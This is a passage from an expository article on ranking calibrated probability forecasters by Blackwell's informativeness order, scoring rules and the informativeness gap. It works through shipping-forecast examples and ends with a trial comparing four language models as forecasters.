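- **Convex functions.** Every continuous convex function has at least as high an average over $A$'s forecasts as over $B$'s.

The users' condition is the one an evaluator cares about, but nobody could check it by going through all possible users. Checking the area condition takes a few lines of arithmetic.

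If $B$'s forecast is a garbling of $A$'s, a user who sees $A$'s forecast can garble it in the same way and act on the result as a user of $B$ would. This earns the same on average as using $B$, so $A$ is worth at least as much to every user.

Garbling also implies the spread condition, which we can show by working backwards from the simulated forecast to the original. When the simulated Moderate gives 70%, Strong's original forecast was 90% in three quarters of the cases and 10% in the rest, which averages 70%. In general, when the simulated forecast is $b$, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the original was $a$ as $h(b\mid a)\,w_A(a)/w_B(b)$, and the second refinement equation implies that these original forecasts average $b$.

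Applying Jensen's inequality to each group of cases that share a forecast $b$, and adding up the results over the groups, then gives the condition on convex functions. The users' condition follows because $\bar u(p)$ is convex.

(The spread describes how the two sets of forecasts are related, and is not a recipe for improving an advisor. If someone tossed coins to replace Moderate's 70% by 90% or 10%, and likewise spread out its 30%, the new forecasts would be distributed just like Strong's. But only 60% of the shipments labelled 90% would be late.)

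For the other direction, suppose that every user does at least as well with $A$. Users with a single threshold are among them, so $V_A(t)\ge V_B(t)$ at every $t$. That is already the area condition, since integrating by parts gives

$$\int_0^t F(u)\,du=\mathbb{E}[\max(t-p,\,0)]=V(t)+t-\bar y,$$

and $t-\bar y$ is the same for both advisors. Conversely, any decision about a single event is a combination of threshold decisions, so an advisor that is at least as good at every threshold is at least as good in every decision. The same holds for continuous convex functions in general, because a straight line plus a sum of threshold payoffs can come as close to one as we like.

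The remaining step, getting from the area condition back to a garbling, is the hard one. Blackwell's proof for two outcomes is geometric. He plots both advisors' areas against $t$, draws a tangent to $A$'s curve, and extends it until it meets $B$'s curve on either side. He then takes every forecast of $B$'s that lies between the two meeting points and moves it at random to one of them, with the odds chosen to keep its average. This raises $B$'s curve to the tangent between those points and leaves the rest unchanged. Repeating this with more tangents brings $B$'s curve as close to $A$'s as desired, and a limiting argument finishes the proof.

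For Moderate and Strong, one tangent is enough. The tangent to Strong's curve at 0.5 meets Moderate's curve at 0.1 and 0.9. Moving each 70% forecast to 90% with probability 75%, and to 10% otherwise, keeps its average at 70%. Moving each 30% forecast to 10% with probability 75%, and to 90% otherwise, keeps its average at 30%. The resulting forecasts have the same distribution as Strong's. Bayes' rule then converts this spread into the garbling that turns Strong's forecasts into Moderate's.

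In 1951 Blackwell proved the full equivalence only for two outcomes. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) credits Sherman and Stein with extending it to any experiment with finitely many signals, and gives a new proof that doesn't require the number of signals to be finite.

### The area test on the four advisors

The table gives the area under each advisor's cumulative distribution up to five points.

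| Advisor | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Moderate | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Strong | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Rare | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.04 | 0.224 | 0.408 |

Comparing the curves at five points is enough here. Each curve is made of straight segments and bends only at forecasts the advisor gives, so if one curve ever falls below another, it does so at one of those forecasts. DeGroot and Fienberg state this shortcut as a theorem. All the curves are equal at 0 and 1.

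Strong's row is never below Moderate's, so Strong dominates Moderate. Strong, Moderate and Rare all dominate Flat. But Rare's area is larger than Strong's at 0.1 and 0.9 and smaller in between, so neither dominates the other. Setting their value functions equal, $0.5(0.9-t)=0.08(1-t)$, gives an upper crossing at a threshold of about 0.88, and by symmetry the lower crossing is at about 0.12.

Rare is more useful than Strong at extreme thresholds. Suppose a late shipment costs \$1,000 and a courier costs \$50, so the threshold is 0.05. Strong never forecasts less than 10%, so a firm using Strong sends a courier every time, as it would with no advice. A firm using Rare can skip the courier in the 8% of cases where the forecast is 0%, which saves \$4 per shipment on average. Strong has higher resolution because it is much more useful than Rare at the middle thresholds.

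Blackwell (1953) proves that, with two outcomes, $A$ dominates $B$ exactly when a user of $A$ can get a miss rate at least as low as a user of $B$ at every false-alarm rate. This means that $A$'s ROC curve is never below $B$'s. The ROC curves of Strong and Rare also cross. Strong has the higher AUROC, but a user who can tolerate no false alarms catches 16% of the late shipments with Rare and none with Strong.

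### Quicker checks

If $B$ ever gives a forecast more extreme than all of $A$'s, we can tell without arithmetic that $A$ does not dominate $B$, because garbling can only average $A$'s forecasts. Strong does not dominate Rare, for example, because Rare sometimes gives a reliable forecast of 100%, while Strong's signals are each wrong one time in ten.

For advisors that use only two forecasts, Blackwell (1951) shows that this condition is also sufficient, so one advisor dominates another if its range contains the other's. Strong dominates Moderate because its range, from 10% to 90%, contains Moderate's, from 30% to 70%. An advisor that gave 40% or 95% would be comparable with neither of them.

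Blackwell used this rule to decide which data to collect. To take invented numbers, suppose that 10% of a population have a disease and 30% carry a gene variant. A researcher knows that either the two are independent, in which case 3% of people have both, or they are linked, in which case 6% do. The researcher can draw people from among the patients, the healthy, the carriers or the non-carriers, and check each person for the other trait. Starting from even odds, a single observation moves the probability of a link to one of two values:

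| Group sampled | Lower value | Higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 36% | 67% |
| Carriers | 47% | 67% |
| Non-carriers | 36% | 51% |
| Healthy | 47% | 51% |

The range for patients contains the other three ranges, so sampling patients is best whatever the researcher plans to do with the result. Blackwell proves that the rarest of the four groups is always the best to sample in this sense, for samples of any size. There is no such general answer when choosing between carriers and non-carriers.

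Scores can rule out dominance but cannot establish it. DeGroot and Fienberg show that if $A$ dominates $B$ and their forecasts are distributed differently, then $A$ has strictly higher resolution under every strictly proper scoring rule. So if two calibrated advisors with different forecast distributions tie under one such rule, or if two such rules rank them in opposite orders, neither dominates. Examples are Moderate and Rare, and the two systems with equal resolution in *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*.

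DeGroot states the same order in terms of the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show income inequality. Here the curve plots the share of an advisor's total forecast probability that comes from its lowest forecasts. $A$ dominates $B$ if $A$'s curve is nowhere higher than $B$'s, meaning that $A$'s forecasts are at least as unequal by this standard. The lower half of Strong's forecasts account for 10% of the total, against 30% for Moderate and 42% for Rare. But the lowest 8% of forecasts account for 1.6% of the total for Strong and none of it for Rare, so those two curves cross and neither advisor dominates the other.

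### The ends of the order, and what lies between

Flat is the least refined calibrated advisor, since anyone can simulate it by ignoring the forecast and repeating the base rate. The most refined is the perfect forecaster, who gives only 0% or 100% and is always right. DeGroot and Fienberg also consider forecasters who must round. If the base rate is 34% and only multiples of 10% are allowed, nobody can repeat the base rate. The least refined calibrated forecaster then gives 30% on 60% of days and 40% on the rest, and so has to separate the days a little.

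Between these ends many pairs are incomparable, and one might hope to get round this by using both advisors. The simplest way is to toss a coin for each case and pass on the forecast of whichever advisor wins. The mixture is calibrated, but DeGroot and Fienberg prove that it never improves on both. Its area curve is the weighted average of the two originals, so it lies above $A$'s curve everywhere only if $B$'s does. An even mixture of Strong and Rare is worth 0.12 at a threshold of 0.5, where Strong alone is worth 0.20. At a threshold of 0.9 it is worth 0.004, half as much as Rare. (Combining the two forecasts for the same case is another matter, because then the user has the information from both.)

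Feng and colleagues note that calibrated advisors form a *lattice* under the Blackwell order, so even when two advisors are incomparable, there are advisors that dominate both, and one of these is the least informative. Its area curve is the higher of the two original advisors' curves at each point. For Strong and Rare, this advisor gives 0% and 100% in 8% of cases each, and about 12% and 88% in 42% of cases each. Its resolution is 0.162, hardly more than Strong's 0.160, so Strong comes close to dominating Rare.

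### Dropping the source of a signal

Garbling often happens unintentionally. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) compares people who see the source of each piece of information, as with raw product reviews, with people who see only the content, as with average ratings or summaries written by a language model. Removing the source is a garbling, so it can't help any user and will usually hurt some.

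Rare shows how much information this can lose. Suppose the tracking feed behind Rare reported only "late" or "on time", and guessed by tossing a coin whenever it had no information. A "late" would then be right in 58% of cases, so a calibrated version of the feed would give probabilities of 42% or 58%. Its resolution would be 0.0064, less than a sixth of Rare's. By the range rule, Moderate would also dominate this version, though it does not dominate Rare.

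Extra data can make up for not seeing the sources. Immorlica and colleagues consider sources that each give a yes-or-no signal, none of which points the wrong way on average. If the average source is a distance $\varepsilon$ from completely uninformative, then people who can't see the sources need at most on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ times as many signals to be at least as well informed, in Blackwell's sense, as people who can. The worst case is much like Rare, with a few perfectly reliable sources among many uninformative ones.

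### What the order does not depend on

If one experiment dominates another, it still does after the base rate changes. Immorlica and colleagues use this to extend results proved for one starting probability to all others. Suppose that the share of late shipments falls from 50% to 20%, but that late and punctual shipments trigger Strong's and Moderate's signals as often as before. Both advisors are now miscalibrated. Correcting this changes Strong's labels to 3% and 69%, and Moderate's to 10% and 37%. Strong's range still contains Moderate's, so Strong still dominates. The argument would no longer apply if the change also made late shipments harder to recognise.

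The order also doesn't depend on how an advisor labels its signals, as long as the user knows what the labels mean. DeGroot and Fienberg define a version of the order, called *sufficiency*, for forecasters who may be miscalibrated. It uses only how the signals are distributed under each outcome. By this definition, the exaggerated version of Moderate is equivalent to Moderate, although a user who took its 90% at face value would do worse. For this reason, *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* recalibrates each person's probability judgments, made before and after seeing an AI's, and then applies the area test to them.

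But the Blackwell order averages over cases, so it can hide differences between them. Suppose two advisors each give 30% or 70% equally often, one by looking up the carrier and the other by looking at the weather. They are equivalent in the Blackwell order, but one may be much better than the other on a particular route. Tang and Zhang use a stricter definition, under which $A$ refines $B$ only if $A$'s signals can simulate $B$'s for every kind of case separately. This guarantees that $A$'s predictions are no worse than $B$'s for any kind of case. Under this definition, neither of the two advisors refines the other.

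### Dominance among real forecasters

Real advisors sometimes dominate one another. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared several AI models that read chest X-rays. It tested them on all payoffs with a single kink, which are equivalent to threshold decisions, and found that one model, a VisionTransformer, was more informative than the others in Blackwell's sense. A hospital choosing among those models for the same task could pick the VisionTransformer without deciding how bad a missed diagnosis is compared with a false alarm.

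For credit ratings, by contrast, *On Comparing the Accuracy of Default Predictions in the Rating Industry* (2008) could not rank Moody's and S&P under any of the partial orders it tried, so which agency looks better depends on how one compares them. The paper treats their ratings as probabilities of default and follows 1,927 borrowers from 54 countries, all rated by both agencies at the end of 1998, until the end of 2002. The lack of a clear winner is perhaps unsurprising, since two firms that rate the same borrowers for the same market are likely to have strengths in different parts of the scale.

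### More than two outcomes

The area test works only for yes-or-no events. If a shipment can be on time, a day late or lost, a forecast is a list of three probabilities, so there is no single line along which to add up areas. The conditions on users, garbling, spreads and convex functions remain equivalent to one another. Börgers proves the link to garbling with a game in which one player picks a way of acting on $B$'s signals and the other picks a garbling of $A$'s. If for every way of acting there is some garbling that does at least as well, then in equilibrium a single garbling does at least as well against all of them, which is possible only if that garbling reproduces $B$ exactly.

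To test for dominance, an evaluator has to search for a garbling matrix. Its entries must be non-negative, each row must add up to 1, and its product with $A$'s matrix must equal $B$'s. These conditions are all linear, so linear programming can determine whether such a matrix exists. Testing the outcomes a pair at a time, or in two groups, is not known to be enough. DeGroot and Fienberg show that dominance on the full forecast implies dominance on every grouping of the outcomes, but they could not find a set of yes-or-no comparisons that implies dominance on the full forecast.

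Dominance is also much more fragile with three outcomes. Blackwell's 1951 paper has an example that can be adapted to shipments. Suppose an advisor raises an alarm for no punctual shipments, half of those that are a day late, and all lost ones. However we add noise to its alarms, the rate for day-late shipments will stay exactly halfway between the other two. Now suppose a far weaker advisor has alarm rates of 40%, 51% and 60%. Since 51% is not halfway between 40% and 60%, adding noise to the first advisor's alarms cannot reproduce these rates. The first advisor therefore does not dominate the second, and some user, perhaps with very odd payoffs, must be better off with the weaker one. With many outcomes, then, a failure to find dominance is weak evidence that neither advisor is better for practical purposes.

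### More than one decision maker

Blackwell's theorem applies to one person deciding alone. When several people act on the same advice and affect each other's payoffs, more informative advice can leave all of them worse off.

*Comparison of Oracles* (Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang, 2025) gives an example in which two rock bands must each choose one of two days for an open-air concert, and a storm will hit on one of those days. If both play on the dry day, each makes \$1 million. If both play in the storm, each loses \$0.3 million. If they choose different days, the band that plays on the dry day makes \$2.6 million and the other loses \$0.1 million.

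If neither band has any information about which day will be dry, they can settle on different days, and each expects \$1.25 million. Neither has a reason to switch, because playing on the same day as the other band is worth only \$0.35 million on average. With a perfect forecast, the dry day is the better choice for each band whatever the other does, so both play then and make \$1 million each. Each band is therefore \$0.25 million worse off with the most refined advisor possible than with Flat.

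Lagziel and colleagues also ask when one public forecaster can match every set of equilibrium outcomes that another can bring about, whatever the game. Their conditions depend on what the players already know, and differ from garbling. Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, find examples of almost every pattern: information can help all the players, only the one who gets it, only the one who doesn't, or nobody. *Positive value of information in games*, by Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, identifies a class of games in which more information benefits all the players. These are roughly the games where one result is best for everyone at once, and the simplest case is a single person deciding alone.

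## Ranking advisors when neither is better for everyone

Neither Moderate nor Rare is better for every user. Moderate is worth more at thresholds between about 36% and 64%, and Rare is worth more at the others. They tie on the Brier score, but Rare does better on the logarithmic score, with a resolution of 0.16 bits against 0.119. To recommend one, an evaluator has to make a further assumption about which score to trust, which decisions users face, or how much weight to give the user who would lose most from the choice.

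### Scores that disagree

Moderate ranks higher under another well-known score, the *spherical score*. This score divides the probability that the advisor gave to what happened by $\sqrt{p^2+(1-p)^2}$ and reverses the sign so that lower is better. It is strictly proper, and an honest report of $q$ has an expected score of $-\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}$. Moderate's resolution under this score is 0.054 and Rare's is 0.047.

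The reason is again the weight on each threshold. For the spherical score, the weight is $(t^2+(1-t)^2)^{-3/2}$, which is about 2.8 at a threshold of 50% and falls to 1 at either end. This helps Moderate, which is strongest at middle thresholds.

If neither of two calibrated advisors is more refined than the other, some strictly proper score will always rank the first higher and another will rank the second higher. DeGroot and Fienberg showed that a more refined advisor beats a less refined one under every strictly proper score, and Krämer proves the converse for calibrated advisors in *Evaluating probability forecasts in terms of refinement and strictly proper scoring rules*. His proof uses the fact that a calibrated advisor's average score, under any strictly proper score, is the average of a strictly convex function of the forecasts. It then applies a theorem of Hardy, Littlewood and Pólya,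 which says that one set of forecasts has the higher average for all convex functions exactly when it is more refined.

We can write down such a pair of scores for Moderate and Rare. The first is the Brier score plus a small multiple of the threshold loss at 50%. This sum is still strictly proper, and because the two advisors tie on the Brier score, even the smallest addition makes Moderate win. Adding the threshold loss at 80% instead makes Rare win. So if two vendors' advisors are unranked, each vendor could pick a respectable score on which its own product wins, and an evaluator would do well to choose the score before seeing any results.

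Foster and Hart give an example with ten cases, where the event happens in five. One forecaster gives 20% five times and 80% five times. The other gives 50% six times, 0% twice and 100% twice. Both are perfectly calibrated, and they differ in much the same way as Moderate and Rare. The second forecaster has the better Brier score, 0.15 against 0.16. (Foster and Hart report 0.30 and 0.32 because they add up the squared errors for both outcomes.) The first forecaster has a slightly better spherical score, 0.1754 against 0.1757, where lower is again better.

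That small margin grows in the family of spherical scores that replace the square with a higher power. As the power goes to infinity, the two forecasters' scores approach 0.20 and 0.30, which are their error rates if each has to answer yes or no. Foster and Hart use the example to show that a procedure designed to match another forecaster's informativeness under the Brier score can fall short under other scores.

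### Settling on one score

The simplest way to rank every pair of advisors is to choose one score and rank them by it. Each advisor then has a single number, so every pair has a winner or a tie, and the ranking can never go in circles. However, *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) states that there is "no clear criterion" for preferring one proper score to another. Its survey includes an argument that the logarithmic score is better because forecasters who dislike risk, and whose reward depends on the score, would depart least from their honest opinions under it. That argument is about how to pay forecasters and doesn't help a user decide which of two honest forecasters to listen to.

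*Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) makes a broader case for always including the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score is the only strictly proper score that is *local*, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. It also has a direct meaning in bits, and expressing the forecast quantity on another scale doesn't change it.

Two of these three advantages disappear for a yes-or-no event. The probability of "no" is one minus the probability of "yes", so every score depends only on the probability given to what happened, and there is no scale to change. With more outcomes, locality makes a difference, but users may not want it. If a shipment is one day late, a planner would rather the advisor had put its remaining probability on two days late than on "lost", but a local score treats those two forecasts alike.

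The logarithmic score can still be read in bits, and this reading shows what choosing the score assumes. Someone could bet their whole fortune at even odds on every shipment, splitting the stake between "late" and "on time" in proportion to the advisor's forecast. In the long run, their money would double every 8.4 bets with Moderate and every 6.25 with Rare. The logarithmic score is therefore the right one for a user whose gains and losses compound. Those of a shipping firm that pays a fixed price for each courier don't compound, so it has no particular reason to rank Rare first.

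### Narrowing the range of decisions

An evaluator may know more about the users' decisions than about which score to use. If the threshold is known, the evaluator can rank the advisors by the value function $V$ at that threshold. Flores and colleagues point out that fixed quotas are also common, as when a hospital has a set number of intensive-care beds. The user then acts on the cases with the highest forecasts until the quota runs out, instead of comparing each forecast with a threshold.

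A firm that knows its quota can also choose between Moderate and Rare. Suppose it has enough couriers for 10% of its shipments. With Rare, it sends them to all the shipments forecast at 100% and a few of those at 50%, and 90% of the couriers go to shipments that would have been late. With Moderate, 70% do. If the firm has couriers for half its shipments, the figure is still 70% with Moderate but falls to 58% with Rare. Moderate is better for quotas between 20% and 80%, and Rare is better for smaller and larger ones. For a known quota, Flores and colleagues recommend comparing advisors by the share of selected cases in which the event happens. If the quota varies, they recommend AUROC, which is higher for Moderate (0.70) than for Rare (0.65).

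Economists have studied a restriction that requires much less knowledge. In a *monotone* decision, both the outcomes and the actions have a natural order, and higher actions become more attractive as the outcome gets higher. One example is deciding how much spare stock to hold against a delay, since a longer delay always favours more stock. The statistician Erich Lehmann proposed in 1988 calling one experiment more informative than another if it is at least as good in every monotone decision. One of his reasons was that Blackwell's order can fail to rank two experiments even when one seems obviously better. For example, it does not rank two instruments that measure the same quantity if the first has errors spread evenly over one hour either way and the second over an hour and a half either way.

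The new order also has a description in terms of noise. Cheng and Kim (2024), in *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*, explain that Blackwell's garbling adds the same noise whatever the outcome, whereas Lehmann's order allows different noise for different outcomes. The only condition is that the noise must push signals upwards more often when the outcome is low than when it is high, so that it can only weaken the link between the two. (The experiments must also satisfy the *monotone likelihood ratio property*, which means that higher signals are relatively more likely under higher outcomes.)

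For three outcomes this can make a large difference. Recall the advisor that raises an alarm for no punctual shipments, half of those that are a day late, and all lost ones, and the far weaker advisor with alarm rates of 40%, 51% and 60%. Garbling can't turn the first into the second, but noise that depends on the outcome can. When there is no alarm, raise one anyway 40% of the time. When there is an alarm, keep it 62% of the time if the shipment is a day late and 60% of the time if it is lost. The alarm rate for day-late shipments becomes

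$$0.5\times0.40+0.5\times0.62=0.51,$$

and the other two rates are 40% and 60%, as required. The noise suppresses slightly more alarms for lost shipments than for day-late ones, so it satisfies Lehmann's condition. The first advisor is therefore at least as good in every monotone decision. Only a user with a stranger problem, such as one who wants to treat day-late shipments differently from both punctual and lost ones, could prefer the second.

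Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2022), in *Comparison of Experiments in Monotone Problems*, turn this into a quick test, motivated by the growing number of prediction algorithms that users have to choose between. The test applies to cases with three outcomes where the stronger advisor has only two signals. It uses the ratio of each signal's probability under one outcome to its probability under the next lower one. The weaker advisor's ratios must all lie between those of the stronger advisor's two signals.

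| Signal | Day late ÷ on time | Lost ÷ day late |
|---|---|---|
| First advisor, alarm | infinite | 2 |
| Second advisor, alarm | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| Second advisor, no alarm | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| First advisor, no alarm | 0.5 | 0 |

Both columns are in order, so the first advisor passes. The stronger advisor in this test needs to have the monotone likelihood ratio property, but the weaker one doesn't. Di Tillio and colleagues give the example of a firm that does best under a centrist parliament, less well under a right-wing one and worst under a left-wing one. An opinion poll that sorts voters from left to right does not follow that order. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that if the poll has only two possible results, it beats another source of information in every monotone decision only when the other source is a garbling of it, which is Blackwell's condition again.

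For a yes-or-no event, considering only monotone decisions does not let us rank any more pairs of advisors. Threshold decisions are already monotone, since acting becomes more attractive as the event becomes more likely, and they are enough to determine the Blackwell order. Cheng and Kim credit Ian Jewitt with the result that the Blackwell order and the order based on monotone decisions coincide when there are only two outcomes. Moderate and Rare therefore stay unranked. Many pairs stay unranked even when there are more outcomes. According to *Information Comparison of Order Statistics, with Applications to Auctions and Voting* (2026), the comparison then typically depends on how a user trades off the two types of error, so the evaluator again needs to know something like a threshold.

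### The informativeness gap

An evaluator who knows nothing about the users can instead ask how badly the choice of advisor could turn out for any of them. Feng and colleagues define the *informativeness gap* of $A$ over $B$ as the largest payoff advantage that $A$ offers over $B$ in any decision of a fixed scale:

$$G(A,B)=\sup_{u}\;\big(\text{payoff with }A-\text{payoff with }B\big),$$

where $u$ ranges over all decisions in which no action's payoff differs by more than 1 between the two outcomes, so that $|u(1,x)-u(0,x)|\le 1$ for every action $x$. Without a limit of this kind, multiplying all payoffs by a thousand would multiply the gap by a thousand too.

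For calibrated advisors the gap has a simple formula:

$$G(A,B)=2\max_{0\le t\le1}\big[V_A(t)-V_B(t)\big].$$

The difference in brackets is also the vertical distance between the two area curves used to test for dominance.

Feng and colleagues prove this with linear programming, but the breakdown of decisions into thresholds gives a shorter argument. In any decision, the advantage of $A$ over $B$ is

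$$\sum_i w_i\,\big[V_A(t_i)-V_B(t_i)\big].$$

Here $w_i$ is again the increase in the slope of $\bar u$ at the kink $t_i$. Each action's line has a slope of $u(1,x)-u(0,x)$, which the definition keeps between −1 and 1, so the weights add up to at most 2. The advantage is largest when the full weight of 2 is at the threshold where $A$ is furthest ahead.

The factor of two arises because the courier decision uses only half of the permitted range of slopes. One action has a slope of 1 and the other, doing nothing, has a slope of 0. In the worst case, the user's two actions have slopes of 1 and −1. An example is a trader who must either buy or sell a contract that pays \$1,000 if a shipment is late and is priced at \$1,000 times $t$. In units of \$1,000, buying earns $p-t$ on average and selling earns $t-p$, so a trader who picks the better side earns $|p-t|$. The graph of that payoff is a V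 with its point at $t$.

At a price of \$500, a trader with Moderate's forecasts earns \$200 per shipment on average and one with Rare's earns \$80, a difference of \$120. At \$700, the trader with Moderate's forecasts still earns \$200, but the one with Rare's earns \$248, which is \$48 more. No other decision on this scale gives either advisor a larger advantage, so Moderate's gap over Rare is 0.12 and Rare's gap over Moderate is 0.048. The table shows the gap of each row's advisor over each column's.

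| Gap of | over Flat | over Moderate | over Strong | over Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 0.20 | – | 0 | 0.12 |
| Strong | 0.40 | 0.20 | – | 0.32 |
| Rare | 0.08 | 0.048 | 0.016 | – |

A zero means that the column's advisor dominates the row's, so the table contains the whole Blackwell order among the four. It also shows the most a user can lose by getting one advisor instead of another. The Blackwell order doesn't rank Rare against either Strong or Moderate, but a user who gets Strong instead of Rare can lose at most 0.016, compared with up to 0.32 for the reverse. Most evaluators would accept Strong as the better advisor.

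### The gap as a distance between forecasts

Feng and colleagues show that the gap is also a kind of distance between the two advisors' forecasts. Pair up the forecasts of $A$ and $B$ in any proportions, and let $\pi(a,b)$ be the share of cases that pairs $a$ with $b$. Then

$$G(A,B)=\min_{\pi}\;\sum_a\Big|\sum_b \pi(a,b)\,(a-b)\Big|.$$

The *earth mover's distance* adds up $|a-b|$ over all pairs. This measure instead combines the differences for each forecast $a$ before taking the absolute value, so differences above and below $a$ cancel. If the $B$ forecasts paired with each $a$ average to $a$, the total is zero. $B$'s forecasts are then a mean-preserving spread of $A$'s, so $B$ dominates.

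To find the gap for Moderate over Rare, we pair Moderate's 70% forecasts with all of Rare's 100% forecasts and half of its 50% ones. These average 58%, which is 12 points below 70%. The rest of Rare's forecasts average 42%, which is 12 points above Moderate's 30%, so the gap is 0.12. For Rare over Moderate, we pair Rare's 100% forecasts with some of Moderate's 70% ones, its 0% forecasts with some of Moderate's 30% ones, and its 50% forecasts with the remaining 70% and 30% ones in equal amounts. The last group averages 50%, so it adds nothing to the gap. The other two add $0.08\times0.3$ each, for a total of 0.048.

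The ordinary earth mover's distance is a poor substitute because it is the same in both directions. It is 0.2 from Flat to Moderate and from Moderate to Flat, although no user can gain by switching from Moderate to Flat.

### What a ranking by the gap assumes

When two advisors each have an advantage over the other somewhere, Feng and colleagues favour the one with the larger gap. By that rule Moderate beats Rare, 0.12 to 0.048. The Brier score ties the same two advisors because the difference in resolution is twice the area between the $V$ curves, whereas the gap is twice their greatest separation. (The difference in resolution can therefore never exceed the gap.)

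Ranking by the gap thus depends on only one hypothetical user on each side. That makes sense for an evaluator who doesn't know who will use the advice and wants to limit the harm to any one user. But if the users are all officials who would evacuate a town once the risk of flooding reached 2%, Moderate's advantage at 50% is irrelevant. Ranking this way also means treating a loss of 0.12 to one user as worse than a loss of 0.048 to another, which is doubtful if the second user has far more money at stake.

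The rule can also rank one advisor above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. The table gives an example with three calibrated advisors for an event with a base rate of 50%. Each row shows how often one advisor gives each forecast.

| Advisor | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 22% | 18% | 10% | 38% | 12% |
| Y | 16% | 34% | 0% | 34% | 16% |
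| Z | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

X's gap over Y is 0.03 and Y's gap over X is 0.02, so X is preferred to Y. Y is preferred to Z by the same figures. But Z's gap over X is 0.04 and X's gap over Z is only 0.01, so Z is preferred to X. With three or more candidates, an evaluator could instead pick the advisor whose largest disadvantage against any rival is smallest. This rule always selects at least one candidate, but here Y and Z tie at 0.03. The Brier score ranks Z first, Y second and X third.

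The gap is generally most useful when it is much larger in one direction than the other, as it is for Strong and Rare. When both gaps are sizeable, an evaluator learns more from the two numbers and the thresholds where they occur than from knowing which advisor wins.

### Extending the gap to miscalibrated advisors

Unlike the Blackwell order, the gap also applies to advisors that are miscalibrated, provided that users take their forecasts at face value. Let $q(p)$ be the event's true frequency when the forecast is $p$, and let $F$ be the cumulative distribution of the forecasts. Feng and colleagues replace the area under $F$ with the *calibration-adjusted* curve

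$$C(t)=\int_0^tF(u)\,du+\mathbb{E}\big[(p-q(p))\,\mathbf 1(p\le t)\big],$$

and prove that the gap is twice the largest value of $C_A(t)-C_B(t)$. For a calibrated advisor the second term is zero, and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

In 2019, Krüger and Ziegel published a curve equivalent to that of Feng and colleagues, who believe they are the first to extend informativeness to miscalibrated forecasts. The curve gives the two-part payoff of a user who trusts the forecasts. Krüger and Ziegel proved that one forecast does at least as well as another under every suitable score exactly when its curve is nowhere lower. Their result can show that one forecast is better than another but not by how much, so Feng and colleagues' new contribution is a measure of how far apart two advisors are.

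The exaggerated version of Moderate gives 10% and 90% when the true frequencies are 30% and 70%. Its gap over Flat is 0.2, because it still separates the shipments for a user with a threshold of 50%. Flat's gap over it is also 0.2, because a user with a threshold just under 90% trusts the 90% forecasts and loses money on them. The two therefore tie on this measure, as they do on the Brier score.

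But miscalibration does not always leave someone worse off. The rain forecaster described earlier, which is slightly miscalibrated on 1% of days and perfect on the rest, has a gap of about 0.495 over a calibrated forecaster who always gives 50%, close to a perfect forecaster's 0.5. The gap in the other direction is zero. The errors do some harm to users with thresholds near 50%, but those users gain far more on the other 99% of days.

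Small calibration errors can do only limited damage. Feng and colleagues prove that if the gap is computed from the forecasts alone, as if both advisors were calibrated, the true gap can be larger by at most the sum of their expected calibration errors. But a small change in the forecasts can change the gap a lot. An advisor might say 51% whenever the event won't happen and 49% whenever it will. Its forecasts are almost identical to Flat's, but a user with a threshold of 50% who trusts it is wrong every time, and Flat's gap over it is about 0.5. Feng and colleagues prove that any measure that tracks the gap reliably must be able to jump when the forecasts change only slightly.

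Estimating the gap requires only a record of forecasts and outcomes. If both advisors forecast the same $n$ cases, giving $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the case with outcome $y_i$, the estimate simplifies to

$$\widehat G(A,B)=2\max_t\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(t-y_i)\,\big[\mathbf 1(a_i\le t)-\mathbf 1(b_i\le t)\big].$$

Only cases where the two forecasts fall on opposite sides of $t$ contribute, since in all others the user would act the same way with either advisor. (The published theorem omits the factor of two from the estimator, although the formula it estimates includes it.) Because the threshold is chosen after the fact to make the estimate as large as possible, the estimate tends to be too high, and two equally good advisors will usually each show a positive gap over the other. This error shrinks with more cases.

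### The gap between language models

Feng and colleagues tried the measure on four language models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Qwen-Plus. These models were small or have since been superseded, so the results are more useful as a trial of the method than as a guide to choosing a model. The models forecast ten kinds of event. Two were rain on one day and rain on two days in a row. For the one-day rain forecasts, the prompt told the models to use only five weather readings, such as humidity and pressure. The other eight events were one-day rises in Bitcoin's price of at least a given amount, from \$100 to \$3,000 or from 0.5% to 4%.

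With four models there are six pairs for each event, or 60 in all. Exact dominance was rare, but Feng and colleagues also count a pair as comparable at a tolerance $s$ if the smaller of its two gaps is at most $s$. At a tolerance of 0.05, more than 80% of the pairs were comparable, and at 0.1 essentially all of them were. In nearly 60% of pairs, the smaller gap was at most 0.1 and the larger was above 0.1, so one model was clearly preferable, while the rest were close to ties.

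The four example advisors give some reason for caution about these tolerances. Moderate and Rare count as comparable at 0.05 because the smaller of their gaps is 0.048, even though Rare is better for most thresholds. Rare and Flat count as interchangeable at 0.1 because Rare's gap over Flat is 0.08. The choice of model can therefore still matter to some users even when the rate of comparability at these tolerances is high.

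In two of the comparisons, the usual measures gave no clear answer:

| Event | Model | Brier score | ECE | Gap over the other | Threshold of largest advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on one day | Gemini | 0.232 | 0.365 | 0.215 | 65% |
| | Qwen | 0.252 | 0.358 | 0.082 | 23% |
| Bitcoin up \$100 | Gemini | 0.284 | 0.168 | 0.118 | 67% |
| | GPT-4o mini | 0.283 | 0.164 | 0.042 | 37% |

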